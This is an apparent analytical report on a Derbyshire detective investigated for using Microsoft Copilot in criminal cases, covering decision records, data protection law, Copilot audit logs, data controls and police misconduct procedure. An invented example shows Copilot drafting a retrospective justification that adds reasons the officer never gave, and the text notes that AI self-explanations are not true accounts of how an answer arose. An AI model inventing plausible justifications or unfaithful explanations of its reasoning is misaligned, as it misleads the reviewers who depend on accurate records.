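The detective may not be able to tell either. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which was either accurate or contained errors. The errors significantly impaired people's memory of the incident. Actively looking for mistakes largely prevented this, as did watching body-worn camera footage. A detective should remember their own decision better than these people remembered an incident they had only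 read about. But no camera records what a detective was thinking, so there is nothing comparable to check a generated reason against.

People who receive a ready-made draft may hardly change it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), a study of people checking AI systems for problems, participants had a tool that drafted their reports, and they submitted 150 of 160 without edits. One participant admitted that with the tool, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." Those reports had far lower stakes than a police decision record, but a busy SIO would also be tempted to accept a draft unchanged.

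### Whether a supervisor would notice

The best recent evidence on whether reviewers can spot AI writing in police work comes from the United States. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues asked 92 police supervisors to assess 80 incident reports. The supervisors had been approving such reports for an average of nearly 22 years. Officers had used Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a draft, for 20 of the reports, but the supervisors didn't know which.

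The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. They rated those reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, according to Adams's summary on the website of the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation. There was no reliable difference in overall quality. The supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group despite the lower accuracy ratings, so the ACLU was too optimistic in concluding that the AI's polish didn't fool experienced managers.

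The accuracy result is limited evidence because it rests on only 20 AI-assisted reports, was one of several ratings, and measures how accurate the reports seemed to reviewers. American patrol reports also differ from records of an SIO's decisions because they mostly describe events that a camera has recorded. The failure to detect AI writing seems more likely to apply in Derbyshire. A supervisor reading a decision record has no recording of the SIO's thoughts to compare it with, so an AI-generated reason could be even harder to spot.

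### Asking Copilot to explain itself

A detective could ask Copilot why it recommended something and save the answer, but the answer would not be a reliable record of how Copilot produced the recommendation.

When the user asks for an explanation, the AI model generates new text that would plausibly follow a request for reasons, rather than looking up a stored log of how it calculated its answer. Simon Thorne made this point in Police Professional, warning that such an explanation doesn't necessarily provide an audit trail.

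Suppose Copilot recommends treating a missing teenager as low risk, and the detective asks why. Copilot replies that she has run away twice before and come home both times. That may be a sensible reason, and it may have influenced the recommendation. But the detective's description of her as "streetwise" in the prompt could have influenced it more, and Copilot might leave that out of its explanation. Asking the same question again could produce a different explanation.

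People also give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning, sometimes in good faith. But a reviewer can ask an officer what they knew and compare the answers with phone records, emails and colleagues' memories. The officer is also accountable for the decision.

A saved conversation is still valuable because it shows what the officer typed, what Copilot replied and, if the system keeps the times, whether the officer asked before or after deciding. It is better evidence than anything Copilot might later generate about itself.

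### An invented example: arresting a suspect now or later

The following case is fictional. A man is stabbed outside a pub on a Friday night and survives. By Saturday afternoon, a witness has named a suspect, R, who doesn't appear to know the police are interested in him. An inspector has to choose between arresting R at once and waiting for CCTV footage from a nearby taxi office. Once they arrest him, the police can hold him without charge for only a limited time.

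The inspector decides to wait and writes this entry:

> Saturday, 16:10. I'm not arresting R today. I plan to do it at 06:00 on Monday. I have one witness and she saw him from across the road. The CCTV is due Sunday night and should show who had the knife. If I bring him in now, I may have to release him before I've seen it. But he lives two streets from the witness and could find out she's talked to us. I rang her at 15:40 and she's going to her sister's till Monday. I thought about arresting him today and searching for the knife, but he's had since last night to get rid of it. If he contacts her or she goes home early, we'll arrest him straight away.

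On Sunday evening the witness goes home to fetch some clothes, and R threatens her in the street. A reviewer can see from the entry that the inspector knew about the danger, had spoken to the witness and had decided what would trigger an earlier arrest. Phone records can confirm the call. The reviewer can therefore criticise the decision itself, and may well conclude that the plan relied too heavily on the witness staying away, or that the inspector gave up on the knife too easily.

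Now suppose that the inspector wrote nothing on Saturday. On Monday, after the threat, they tell Copilot that they delayed R's arrest to wait for CCTV and that the witness had somewhere else to stay. They ask for a decision record entry justifying this, and get the following:

> Following careful consideration of all available information, I decided to defer the arrest of R pending receipt of CCTV footage. I considered an immediate arrest but concluded that it would risk undermining the evidential position. I assessed the risk to the witness as manageable, as she had alternative accommodation and had received appropriate safety advice. This approach was proportionate and necessary, and I kept it under continuous review.

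Copilot's version sounds more professional than the inspector's own entry, but a reviewer couldn't tell from it whether the inspector knew on Saturday how close R lived to the witness. Nor could they tell whether the inspector considered an immediate arrest that afternoon or Copilot introduced the idea two days later. The prompt didn't mention safety advice or continuous review. Both may have happened, as they often do in such cases, but Copilot added them because they suit this kind of text. Copilot's version also doesn't explain what "manageable" meant or what would have made the inspector arrest R sooner.

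Interviewing the inspector would help less than it should, because by then they will have read the generated version and may have come to believe it. The system's time stamp would show that the entry was made on Monday, but not which of its reasons the inspector had on Saturday. If the Copilot conversation survives, it could settle some of this. In a real inquiry into such use, investigators could sensibly start by comparing the times and wording of the prompts with the decision records.

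An officer could write the second entry without any AI. Officers already used "boilerplate prose", according to earlier American research that Walley and Glasspoole-Bird discuss. But an officer who pads their own entry at least knows which parts are padding. If the inspector had used Copilot on Saturday, given it all the facts and corrected the result, the entry could have been good.

### The case for letting detectives use it

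The best argument for allowing such use is that detectives miss things. The College of Policing's *Making good decisions* (2023) cites consistent evidence that an early belief in a suspect's guilt affects how investigators interpret later evidence. Telling investigators to "consider the opposite" might help, as it may lead them to generate more hypotheses. The College also recommends testing decisions on colleagues and supervisors. Copilot is available at any hour, including at night, when there may be no suitable colleague to ask.

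Without giving any details of the case, a detective could ask Copilot for ten reasons why a person might leave home without their phone. Nine may be useless, but they take only a minute to read. If the tenth is something the detective had not considered, it could change the investigation. Invented facts do less harm here because the detective isn't relying on the answer as evidence and still has to check each possibility against the case.

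Batista and Griffiths's results modestly support asking Copilot to argue against a theory. People did better when the chatbot contradicted their guess than when it behaved normally, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. They did best when given examples unrelated to their guess, which is a reason for a detective to get the CCTV footage as well as ask for objections.

Copilot could also improve poor records. In Hertfordshire, an officer with dyslexia reported huge time savings and believed that ADA had improved their written statements. The AI statements averaged about four grammatical errors, compared with nearly nine in officers' own statements, although the officers' were easier to read. The tool helped people who struggled with writing, while experienced officers produced better statements without it. A senior detective is more likely to be experienced, but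 plenty of good investigators write badly. A clear entry that the officer has carefully checked is better than a two-line note that nobody can follow.

Saving time is a weaker argument. Hertfordshire's figures implied that officers spent an extra 18.5 minutes per incident when they used ADA, partly because they had to check its output. The evaluators thought that more careful interviews might explain some of the extra time. An earlier randomised trial of Draft One, *No Man's Hand* (2024), found that it did not make report writing faster. Yet 48% of the officers who had used the tool said in a follow-up survey that it saved them time, according to *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025). In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), officers reported that a different product saved them about 22 minutes per report. The product's developers carried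 out that evaluation, and the Draft One trial is a good reason not to rely on users' impressions of speed.

The benefits are easiest to keep if the officer thinks first. A senior investigating officer could write down a provisional decision with reasons, ask Copilot for objections and missed options, and then write the final entry themselves. The entry could say, for example, that Copilot suggested searching the house immediately and explain why the officer disagreed. This would treat Copilot much like any other adviser and leave the reasoning open to challenge. The allegation about the Derbyshire detective's decisions will look much less serious if the detective's records contain entries like that, and far worse if Copilot's reasons appear there as the detective's own.

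## Entering case information into Copilot

Investigators should find it easier to establish whether the detective entered case information into Copilot than how far the detective relied on its advice. The harm that entering such information could do depends largely on the version, because Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products that handle users' input very differently. TechSpot refers only to "Microsoft Copilot", and no other press report on the case specifies the version.

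### Three products called Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the full workplace version, built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Copilot Chat is the basic workplace version, a chat window for people who sign in with a work account. Microsoft also offers a consumer version for personal use. It has renamed Copilot Chat from "Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat" to "Microsoft Copilot Chat", which makes the products even harder to tell apart in a news story.

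Derbyshire presumably approved a workplace version in May 2025, since police forces already have contracts with Microsoft that cover those versions. The detective could still have used either a workplace or a consumer version, because which one opens on a laptop can depend on the account the user has signed in with.

### From the prompt to the answer

Suppose the inspector in the invented pub stabbing tells Copilot Chat that a named witness is staying at her sister's, gives the address and asks how to keep her safe until Monday. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes what happens next. The prompt goes to an orchestrator, a program that coordinates safety checks. If the force has left web search on, the orchestrator may send a short query to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It then passes the prompt and any search results to the language model, which generates a reply. Microsoft saves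 the prompt and reply in Exchange, the system that holds the force's email, before the inspector sees the reply. If the inspector attaches the witness's statement, a copy also goes to their OneDrive, the force's online file storage.

The address is now in one more place, though still within the force's Microsoft account. The Bing query is riskier. Microsoft removes the names of the user and the organisation and normally sends only a few words, but those words can come from the prompt. In Microsoft's example, a user mentions a possible acquisition of a company, Fabrikam, and asks about its finances. Bing receives "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", which leave out the acquisition but include the company's name. A detective who asked for background on a suspect could therefore send the suspect's name to Bing, which runs in data centres around the world under different terms from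 the rest of Copilot.

The full version of Copilot can search work emails and files, which creates a different risk. As Microsoft explains, it can open only what the user is allowed to see, but some files have looser permissions than anyone intended. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a consultant's blog post, gives the example of Copilot using a payroll spreadsheet to answer a warehouse worker. In a police station, the file might be a child's interview in a folder that every detective can open. A colleague with no need to see the interview would previously have had to go looking for it, but with the full version they might come across it while asking about something else.

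### How the risks differ between versions

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Chat at work | Consumer Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources for its answers | The web, the prompt, and work files, emails and chats the user can open | The web and whatever the user supplies | The web and whatever the user supplies |
| Use of chats to train Microsoft's models | No | No | Yes, unless the user opts out |
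| How long chats last | Depends on the force's settings | Depends on the force's settings | 18 months, unless the user deletes them sooner |
| Can the force search them? | Yes | Yes | Only if it has set up a way to capture them |

The consumer version carries the greatest risk of disclosure outside the force. Microsoft tells users not to enter confidential or sensitive personal data that they wouldn't want it to use. It removes details such as names, phone numbers and addresses before training, and it doesn't train its models on uploaded files. But a prompt that describes a victim as the only midwife in a particular village can identify her without any of those details. Microsoft's reviewers also read some consumer conversations, and users can't opt out of that.

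TechSpot compared the Derbyshire allegation with a 2023 case in which Samsung employees put confidential code and meeting information into ChatGPT. The comparison is fair if the detective used the consumer version of Copilot, but a bit strong if he or she used a workplace version, where Microsoft says prompts and replies have the same contractual protection as the organisation's email.

Even prompts entered into the workplace version of Copilot can be processed outside the UK. Microsoft promised to store UK organisations' Copilot chats in the UK, but when the nearest data centres are busy, a model in another region may generate the reply. Microsoft promised European Union customers that their prompts would stay within the EU's data boundary, but this did not cover the UK. It then said it would give UK customers the option of processing inside the country "under normal operations" by the end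 of 2025, about halfway through the period the IOPC is examining. Copilot can also use models from another company, Anthropic. The in-country commitment does not cover those models, but Microsoft leaves them off by default in the UK. Whether Derbyshire took up the option of UK processing is not public.

Microsoft said in an older description of the full version that monitoring for abuse gives it no "standing access" to customers' data. This rules out routine reading of prompts by support staff, but not access on a particular occasion, such as when a customer reports a fault.

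### What data protection law requires

Police investigating crime come under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, rather than the general rules that apply to most organisations. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, passed in June that year, amended Part 3. The Act took effect in stages, so some of the law changed during the period under investigation.

The chief constable is the "controller", the person legally responsible for how the force uses personal data. When Microsoft handles workplace prompts, it is a "processor", which acts on the controller's instructions. Part 3 requires a written contract between them and forbids the processor to use subcontractors without the controller's authorisation. Microsoft's workplace terms are meant to meet such requirements. No such contract with the force would cover a detective's personal account. Microsoft is an independent controller for Bing queries,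 even those that come from a workplace version of Copilot.

Part 3 does not ban AI assistants, but it requires police to use personal data lawfully, securely and for a specified purpose, to use no more than they need, and to keep it accurate. The inspector could have asked how to protect a witness without giving her name or her sister's address, so including them would be hard to defend as necessary. Police must also separate facts from personal opinions as far as possible. An AI summary can, for instance, turn a neighbour's suspicion that a man sells drugs into a statement that he does.

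Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Unless the person consents, the use must be strictly necessary for law enforcement and meet a further condition listed in the Act. With or without consent, the force needs a policy document explaining how it complies. Rape investigations involve a lot of sensitive data, and a force would find it difficult to show that using Copilot was strictly necessary for a summary an officer could have written without it.

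The law also restricts sending police data abroad. It used to be unclear how the restrictions applied to foreign cloud companies, but the 2025 Act expressly allows transfers to an overseas processor under a suitable contract.

Forces must log certain operations in their automated systems, including when somebody consults or discloses personal data. The logs must give the date and time and, as far as possible, the person's identity. They also had to give the justification until the 2025 Act removed that requirement. Copilot's audit log fits the newer rule better because it records who used Copilot and when, but not their reason.

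The rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. Until February 2026, police could not make such a decision if it had a serious adverse effect on someone, unless the law required or authorised it. They now have more freedom to do so, with safeguards such as a chance to challenge the decision, but the tighter restriction remains where sensitive data is involved. Under the amended law, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A detective who reads Copilot's advice, compares it with the evidence and then arrests a suspect is clearly involved. A lawyer could argue that a detective who approves every recommendation after a two-second glance is not meaningfully involved, but the published allegations don't include that.

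A police force must assess how high-risk processing is likely to affect people's data before it begins. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), which enforces data protection law, drafted a 169-page assessment of its own planned use of the full version of Copilot. The assessment concentrated on what would change once Copilot could reach data across the office's Microsoft services. The Derbyshire force has not published an equivalent, if it has one.

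The Commissioner had made no known public statement on the Derbyshire case by early December 2026, but may still know of it. A force must report a personal data breach to the Commissioner within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk, and these reports are not normally public.

### A breach by the force, a broken rule and a crime

A force that gave its officers Copilot without adequate security or a proper assessment could be in breach of Part 3 even if every officer followed the force's instructions. The Commissioner could reprimand the force, order changes or fine it up to £17.5 million.

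Breaking the force's own conditions is a disciplinary matter for the officer, even if nobody outside the force has seen the data. If the inspector used Copilot Chat with web search off and processing in the UK, the witness's address might never have left systems where the force already kept such information. Entering it would still break a ban like Derbyshire's, although some forces might have allowed it. Using a workplace version makes the conduct less dangerous, which could affect how serious it looks.

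To commit a criminal offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act, an officer would have to obtain or disclose personal data knowingly or recklessly without the controller's consent. The penalty is a fine. An accused officer could argue that disclosing the data was necessary to prevent or detect crime, or that they reasonably believed the chief constable would have agreed. The second argument would be harder to make for an officer who had read a written ban. It is also debatable whether typing data into a system that Microsoft runs for the force counts as disclosure. Prosecutors could argue this much more easily if the officer had used a consumer account. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a different situation, where an officer opens records they have no authority to see.

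No published report accuses the detective of either offence.

### Reconstructing what an officer typed

How Derbyshire's internal review found the alleged use is not public. But the workplace versions of Copilot leave an audit log and saved conversations, which investigators can use.

According to Microsoft, each entry in the audit log gives the user, the time, the program in which they used Copilot, the files Copilot opened and whether it searched the web. The entry identifies each prompt and reply by a number but doesn't include their wording. Microsoft's training material is less precise and can suggest that the log contains the prompts themselves, but CIAOPS also says that the wording is stored elsewhere. Microsoft lists a separate type of entry for when a user copies or exports Copilot's text. In a case about decision records, an entry showing that an officer copied a reply at 15:12,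 followed by a new decision at 15:14, would be strong evidence of where the wording came from, though the log wouldn't show where the officer pasted it.

The wording of a Copilot chat is in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Microsoft explains that ordinary users can't open the folder, but authorised staff can search it with a tool designed for legal and internal investigations. Deleting a chat from the screen doesn't necessarily destroy it. If a force keeps chats for 30 days and an officer deletes one on day 10, investigators can still find it until at least day 30. A legal hold, an instruction to preserve a mailbox, suspends permanent deletion while it lasts. If nothing requires the force to keep a deleted chat, it can disappear permanently in about a week.

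Administrators therefore have to choose the right settings in advance. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* warns that existing retention policies do not include its newer setting for Copilot chats, so someone has to select it. A force with careful rules for keeping email could still have none for Copilot.

Audit log entries also expire. The standard log keeps them for 180 days, and CIAOPS notes that more expensive licences can extend this to a year. When Derbyshire referred the detective to the IOPC on 23 June 2026, a standard log would have gone back only to 25 December 2025. The first seven months of the period under investigation would have been missing unless the force had longer retention or had already exported the entries. Saved conversations could fill the gap if they survived.

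Even complete records identify only the account used, so investigators may need other evidence that the detective was at the keyboard. The records show that Copilot replied, but not whether the detective read the whole reply, believed it or had already made up their mind. With the full version, a log entry listing a witness statement doesn't prove that the officer chose that file, because Copilot may have found it during a search. The prompt would help to settle this. "Summarise the attached statement" and "what's new on my cases?" could both put the same file in the log, but the first is much closer to what people mean by entering information.

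An empty log is even weaker evidence, because an officer might have used a personal phone or typed in details from memory on a home computer. Investigators would probably need the device, the officer's cooperation or data from Microsoft to recover those chats, and the officer could have deleted the history.

### Written bans and technical controls

A written ban applies to everything an officer might type, on any device and in any wording. It can cover a description that identifies someone without naming them, such as "the midwife in the village". But it doesn't block officers from typing the information, and the force won't know about a breach unless somebody checks.

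A force can label a file as sensitive and set a rule that prevents Copilot from using any file with that label. Microsoft introduced this feature in November 2024, six months before Derbyshire approved Copilot. Microsoft did not begin extending the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in all locations, including the user's device, until mid-April 2026, according to its *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026). The rule does not cover unlabelled files, and a paragraph that an officer retypes from a labelled file has no label.

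A newer approach is to block prompts. Software checks what the user types for specified kinds of information, such as card numbers or postal addresses, and refuses to process the prompt if it finds any. This feature arrived as a preview in November 2025, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025). Microsoft's notice gave late March to late April 2026 for the general release. Administrators can add their own patterns, so a force could presumably block anything that looks like a crime reference number.

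Such a filter should catch the sister's address if it recognises the format. It would probably miss "her ex knows which school the kids go to", which contains no number or address but could be the most sensitive sentence in the file. It could also stop an officer from tidying a harmless letter because the station's address is at the top. Staff who are repeatedly blocked in this way may switch to their own phones, where the force can't see what they enter.

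A Microsoft employee told a customer in February 2026 that labels alone don't prevent uploads to other companies' AI tools. The employee said encryption can hide a file's contents from the AI, and a separate rule on the user's device can block the upload (Microsoft (2026)). Neither measure stops an officer from typing in the facts by hand.

Alerts notify staff without stopping the officer, so the information is already in the system, and someone still has to read and understand the alert. Alerts can detect patterns that a filter would miss, such as an officer consulting Copilot forty times during one murder inquiry. Microsoft says its default rule for sensitive prompts starts in a test mode that only logs what it finds, so a force could switch the rule on and think it was protected when nothing was being blocked.

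It is unknown which of these controls Derbyshire had. Microsoft didn't yet offer prompt blocking for Copilot in the summer of 2025, so it would be unfair to criticise the force for not using it. But labels and audit logs were available from the start, and a force that banned officers from entering case data could have checked a sample of prompts every month for compliance.

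## How the watchdog investigates and what counts as gross misconduct

Different people decide different parts of a police disciplinary case, and the tests get harder to meet as the case proceeds. An allegation at first only has to merit a closer look, but a panel must eventually be satisfied that it is true and serious enough to justify dismissal. The detective's case has reached the notice stage, and the IOPC is still investigating.

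| Stage | Who decides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the matter | The force | Is there an indication that an officer may have committed a crime or behaved in a way that would justify disciplinary proceedings? |
| Voluntary referral | The force | Is the matter grave, or are the circumstances exceptional? |
| Type of investigation | The IOPC | How serious is the matter, and what does the public interest require? |
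| Notice to the officer | The IOPC's investigator | If true, would this be misconduct or gross misconduct? |
| Case to answer | The IOPC, after asking for the force's views | Is there enough evidence for a reasonable panel to find misconduct or gross misconduct? |
| Facts | The panel at the hearing | Is it more likely than not that this happened? |
| Breach and seriousness | The panel | Did the officer breach professional standards, and could the breach justify dismissal? |
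| Sanction | The panel | Which outcome best serves the purpose of misconduct proceedings, given how serious the conduct was? |

Most of these tests come from the Police Reform Act 2002 and two sets of regulations made in 2020 and later amended, one on complaints and investigations and the other on officers' conduct.

### From the force to the IOPC

Derbyshire's professional standards department, which handles complaints and discipline, needed only an indication of possible misconduct, not proof, to record the matter after the force's internal review.

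Forces must refer some matters to the IOPC even if the evidence looks weak. These include deaths and serious injuries after contact with the police, and allegations of serious corruption or serious sexual offences. The IOPC's *Oversight* (2026), a newsletter for people who handle police complaints, tells forces to make these referrals without delay, even when the incident happens at a weekend.

Derbyshire's referral was voluntary, which suggests that the force did not think the allegations fell into a category that requires referral, such as serious corruption. It still had good reason to refer the case, because it had approved Copilot and set the conditions for its use. In an internal investigation, the force would have been judging an officer under its own rules, which may not have been clear.

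The IOPC can leave a case with the force (a local investigation), control the work of the force's investigators (a directed investigation), or use its own staff (an independent investigation). Emily Barry of the IOPC said it was right to investigate the detective "independently", so this is presumably an independent investigation.

That choice is unusual. The IOPC's figures for 2025/26 show 7,088 referrals and 316 independent investigations, or about 4.5 for every 100 referrals. Many referrals are not accusations. If a man collapses and dies shortly after officers speak to him, the force has to refer the death even if nobody suspects the officers of anything. The share of misconduct allegations that lead to an independent investigation could therefore be quite different from 4.5%, so the figures don't show that the detective's case is among the worst 4.5% of police misconduct cases. They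 also don't cover his or her referral, which came in the following financial year.

The IOPC's decision to use its own investigators shows that it considered the allegations serious enough, or important enough to the public, to do so. It may also have been influenced by how few forces have dealt with a case like this and how many officers now have Copilot. The decision doesn't make the allegations more likely to be true.

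A directed investigation can also concern very serious conduct. *Call handlers jailed for misusing police systems*, from the IOPC, describes an investigation the IOPC directed that ended with two police call handlers in prison. One of them had admitted passing sensitive information to a known criminal.

### The notice and the interview

The detective's notice specifies gross misconduct, but that is only the investigator's first assessment. The investigator can revise it in either direction as evidence comes in.

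The notice also tells officers that they can get advice and have a "police friend", usually a colleague or staff association representative, to support them. It warns that keeping quiet about something in the interview and relying on it later may harm their case. Officers must attend a misconduct interview, but nobody can force them to answer questions. They can also give a written account.

A sensible investigator would want the detective's Copilot chats, the audit logs and the decision records before the interview. Without them, the detective would have to answer general questions about a year of work from memory. The investigator would also need the detective's training record and the force's conditions as officers received them.

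A hearing in April 2026 shows how useful computer records can be. Devon & Cornwall Police's *Notice Under Regulation 43* (2026) sets out the case of a temporary sergeant who took two exams to renew her licence to carry out specialist searches. Instructors told her to close everything on her laptop except the exam. She denied cheating and said that, because of recent eye surgery, she hadn't realised the revision booklet was open. Computer evidence showed that she had switched between the exam and the booklet nine times, and the panel found the allegation proved. (She failed the exam anyway.)

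Investigators had far less evidence in a case involving a chief constable of Humberside. According to the IOPC's *Investigation into conduct of senior officer*, there was little independent evidence such as video, notes or records, so much depended on what witnesses remembered. The chief constable denied all the allegations. If the Copilot records survived, the detective's case should be closer to the exam case, at least on what the detective typed, though it will be harder to establish why they typed it.

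### Whether there is a case to answer

At the end of the investigation, the investigator writes a report. The IOPC asks the force for its views and then decides whether the officer has a case to answer. It can direct the force to hold a hearing, and the force has to comply.

An officer has a case to answer if a reasonable panel could find misconduct or gross misconduct on the evidence. The panel that hears the case can still clear the officer. In one case that the IOPC sent to a hearing, the panel decided in October 2025 that the officer had not breached the standards. The officer had resigned nine months earlier, so leaving the police doesn't necessarily stop the process.

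The IOPC could also decide that the detective has a case to answer only for misconduct. That would normally lead to a misconduct meeting, a less formal proceeding that can't result in dismissal. If the authorities agree to take no further action, nobody can mention the matter in the officer's appraisals, according to the IOPC's *Information for police*, but the officer may still get training or advice.

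### The hearing and the possible sanctions

A retired assistant chief constable chaired the panel in the exam case, alongside two independent members. A legally qualified adviser joined by video link. The sergeant chose not to attend, and the panel went ahead without her after considering whether that would be fair.

The force had to prove the case on the balance of probabilities. This is the standard in civil courts and is much lower than in a criminal trial, where the jury has to be sure. The panel decided what had happened, then whether it breached the standards, and then whether the breach was misconduct or gross misconduct. It considered the sanction only after that.

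A case can fail at any of these steps. A panel might accept that the detective asked Copilot about a suspect's likely movements but decide that the force's rules allowed it. Or it might find a breach but decide that a written warning is enough.

After a finding of gross misconduct, the panel can dismiss the officer without notice, reduce their rank or give a final written warning. The panel's main aim is to protect public confidence in the police, not to punish. It also aims to maintain standards and stop the officer from repeating the misconduct. Officers dismissed for gross misconduct go on a barred list, which other forces check before hiring. The list also includes officers who resign or retire first, if the panel would have dismissed them. An officer can appeal to a Police Appeals Tribunal.

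### How long a case takes

The IOPC investigated the chief constable of Gloucestershire for a year from August 2024 over his response to a reported data breach. When a force's own investigation reaches 12 months, the force must send the IOPC a report explaining the delay, and another every six months after that.

Waiting for a hearing can add many months. The Devon and Cornwall sergeant also faced an allegation about abusive Instagram messages she sent in May 2023. The investigator did not report on them until July 2025, and the hearing was nine months later. The exam allegation took under seven months from the exam to the hearing, but it concerned less than a day's work on one laptop.

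The detective's case covers thirteen months and an unknown number of criminal investigations. If the IOPC takes a year, it will finish around August 2027, and any hearing could easily fall in 2028.

### Hearings before criminal trials

If an officer also faces criminal charges, the conduct regulations require forces to proceed with the misconduct case unless that would prejudice the criminal one. In practice, many misconduct hearings are held only after the criminal case.

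The main argument for holding misconduct proceedings before the criminal case is that this avoids delay. A criminal case can take years, during which a suspended officer stays on full pay and witnesses forget things. The public may also wonder why someone who has plainly broken the rules is still a police officer.

Defence lawyers have good reasons to prefer that a misconduct hearing wait until after any criminal trial. An officer may lose their job by staying silent before the panel, but explaining everything would reveal their defence to the prosecution. Press coverage of the hearing could also influence jurors. If a panel dismissed an officer and a jury then acquitted them of the same conduct, the officer would probably find the results hard to reconcile, although they would be consistent because the standards of proof differ.

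Derbyshire police have held a misconduct hearing before the related criminal case ended, in a matter unrelated to AI. IOPC's *Ex-Derbyshire detective jailed over fatal collision* concerns a detective chief inspector who left the force before it approved Copilot. In August 2024 an accelerated hearing, a faster procedure for cases with strong evidence, ruled that he had committed gross misconduct by using a police car for private trips to places such as a leisure centre. The hearing did not cover the collision, and it was not publicised until the criminal case was over. A court later jailed him for dangerous driving. Holding the hearing first seems much easier to defend when the two sets of allegations can be separated like this.

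No public report says that the detective in the Copilot case is under criminal investigation, so this problem may never arise. But if the detective used Copilot in cases that have yet to reach trial, evidence at a public hearing could affect the suspects' trials. The panel could deal with this by hearing some evidence in private or restricting what journalists report.

### Which professional standards might apply

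Officers in England and Wales have to meet the ten Standards of Professional Behaviour in the conduct regulations. According to TechSpot, the IOPC will determine whether the detective breached professional standards, but the article doesn't identify which ones. The standards matched to each allegation below are therefore this report's own analysis, and the IOPC could choose different ones.

The standard on orders and instructions requires officers to follow force policies as well as direct orders. It most obviously fits the allegation about case information. The IOPC would have to show that Derbyshire's conditions applied to the detective and prohibited something the detective entered. The sergeant in the exam case had heard the instruction in a briefing just before she ignored it. An officer who clicked past a policy on the intranet a year earlier may have broken it just as clearly, but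 is less to blame. The allegations about decisions and risk are harder to fit here, since it isn't clear that the conditions ruled out asking for advice.

**Duties and responsibilities.** Officers have to be diligent, so the question would be whether the detective did the thinking the job requires. Evidence that they had copied a risk assessment from Copilot without checking it against the file would support finding a breach, and evidence that they had rejected half of Copilot's suggestions would weigh against one. The panel might need another senior investigator to explain what competent detectives do.

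In the exam case, Devon & Cornwall Police's panel found a breach of this standard partly because the sergeant hadn't prepared. It noted that her cheating could have got her accredited for counter-terrorism searches. A panel can therefore consider what might have happened, which would matter if Copilot gave poor advice on risk but nobody was harmed.

The confidentiality standard allows officers to access or disclose information only in the proper course of their duties. The detective was presumably entitled to see the case files, so the issue is whether typing parts of them into Copilot was a proper use. That may depend partly on which version of Copilot the detective used.

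Most confidentiality cases involve officers looking at information they had no valid reason to see. At a 2026 hearing, North Yorkshire Police (2026) accused an officer of breaching the standards on confidentiality, orders and instructions, and discreditable conduct. The officer admitted using police systems on rest days. In the call handlers' case, Barry said that disclosing police information without a valid reason was the most common form of corruption handled by the IOPC's anti-corruption unit. According to the published allegations in the Derbyshire case, the detective was using case information to work on the case. Nobody has publicly suggested that the detective leaked anything to a criminal or looked up a neighbour.

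A breach of the honesty and integrity standard would be the most damaging finding and probably the hardest to prove. A panel considering dishonesty first asks what the officer actually knew or believed, and then whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. Using Copilot is not dishonest in itself, and neither is failing to mention it when nobody expects officers to. But it would be dishonest if the detective had asked Copilot to invent reasons for an old decision and then recorded them as their original thinking, or had lied to a supervisor about who wrote a risk assessment. The allegation that the detective used Copilot to "justify decisions" may or may not cover conduct like this.

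Forces often add a charge of discreditable conduct, which covers behaviour that undermines confidence in the police. The panel in the exam case found that both the messages and the cheating breached that standard. Such a breach tends to follow from the others, so people would probably learn little from it about what the detective had done.

### From a mistake to gross misconduct

Breaking a rule is not always misconduct. For example, an officer might delete the names from a burglary interview before pasting it into Copilot but miss a surname on page 31. An informal conversation may be enough to deal with that mistake.

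The regulations use the term "practice requiring improvement" for work or behaviour that falls short without being misconduct. This might cover an officer who had only a vague idea of the conditions, pasted in two or three interviews and admitted it when asked. The usual response is the Reflective Practice Review Process, a non-disciplinary process in which the officer discusses with a manager what went wrong and how to avoid it. Officers whose general performance stays poor go through a separate procedure, which can also end in dismissal.

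Misconduct is a breach serious enough to justify disciplinary action, which means at least a written warning. No formula separates it from gross misconduct. Following College of Policing guidance, panels assess how blameworthy the officer was, how much harm the conduct caused or risked, and any aggravating or mitigating factors.

The most important factor in the case is probably whether the detective knew about the ban. If the detective read it and ignored it, the conduct was deliberate. If the force buried the ban in a long document, the failure would look more like carelessness, though it is reasonable to expect a senior officer to check the rules before using a new tool on serious cases.

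Repetition can make a minor breach serious, and it is much worse after a warning. In the IOPC's *Recommendation* (2026), a Warwickshire officer on probation kept misusing police computers after going through reflective practice for it. The IOPC recommended that the force regularly check the computer use of officers in that position. If nobody had told the detective to stop, fifty prompts might reflect a single misunderstanding of the rules.

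Rank also counts against an officer. In June 2026 a panel considered inappropriate messages that a former detective sergeant had sent to someone he supervised. According to the Metropolitan Police, the panel found gross misconduct because he had acted deliberately and held a position of trust as a supervisor. The facts of the Copilot case are entirely different, but the same reasoning about rank would apply because junior detectives copy senior ones.

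Senior officers can also be held responsible for how they handle other people's alleged misconduct. In the IOPC's *Gloucestershire Constabulary Chief Constable and senior staff member to face gross misconduct* (2025), the chief constable was accused of not acting properly on a report that someone else had searched police systems without authority. If any Derbyshire managers knew about the detective's use of Copilot and let it continue, the IOPC could look at their conduct too.

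An officer's use of a chatbot can cause harm even if no information leaks. A witness might lose trust in the police if she learned that her address had been entered into one. Still, a panel should take a wrongly graded threat to someone's life far more seriously than an unauthorised summary of a shoplifting interview.

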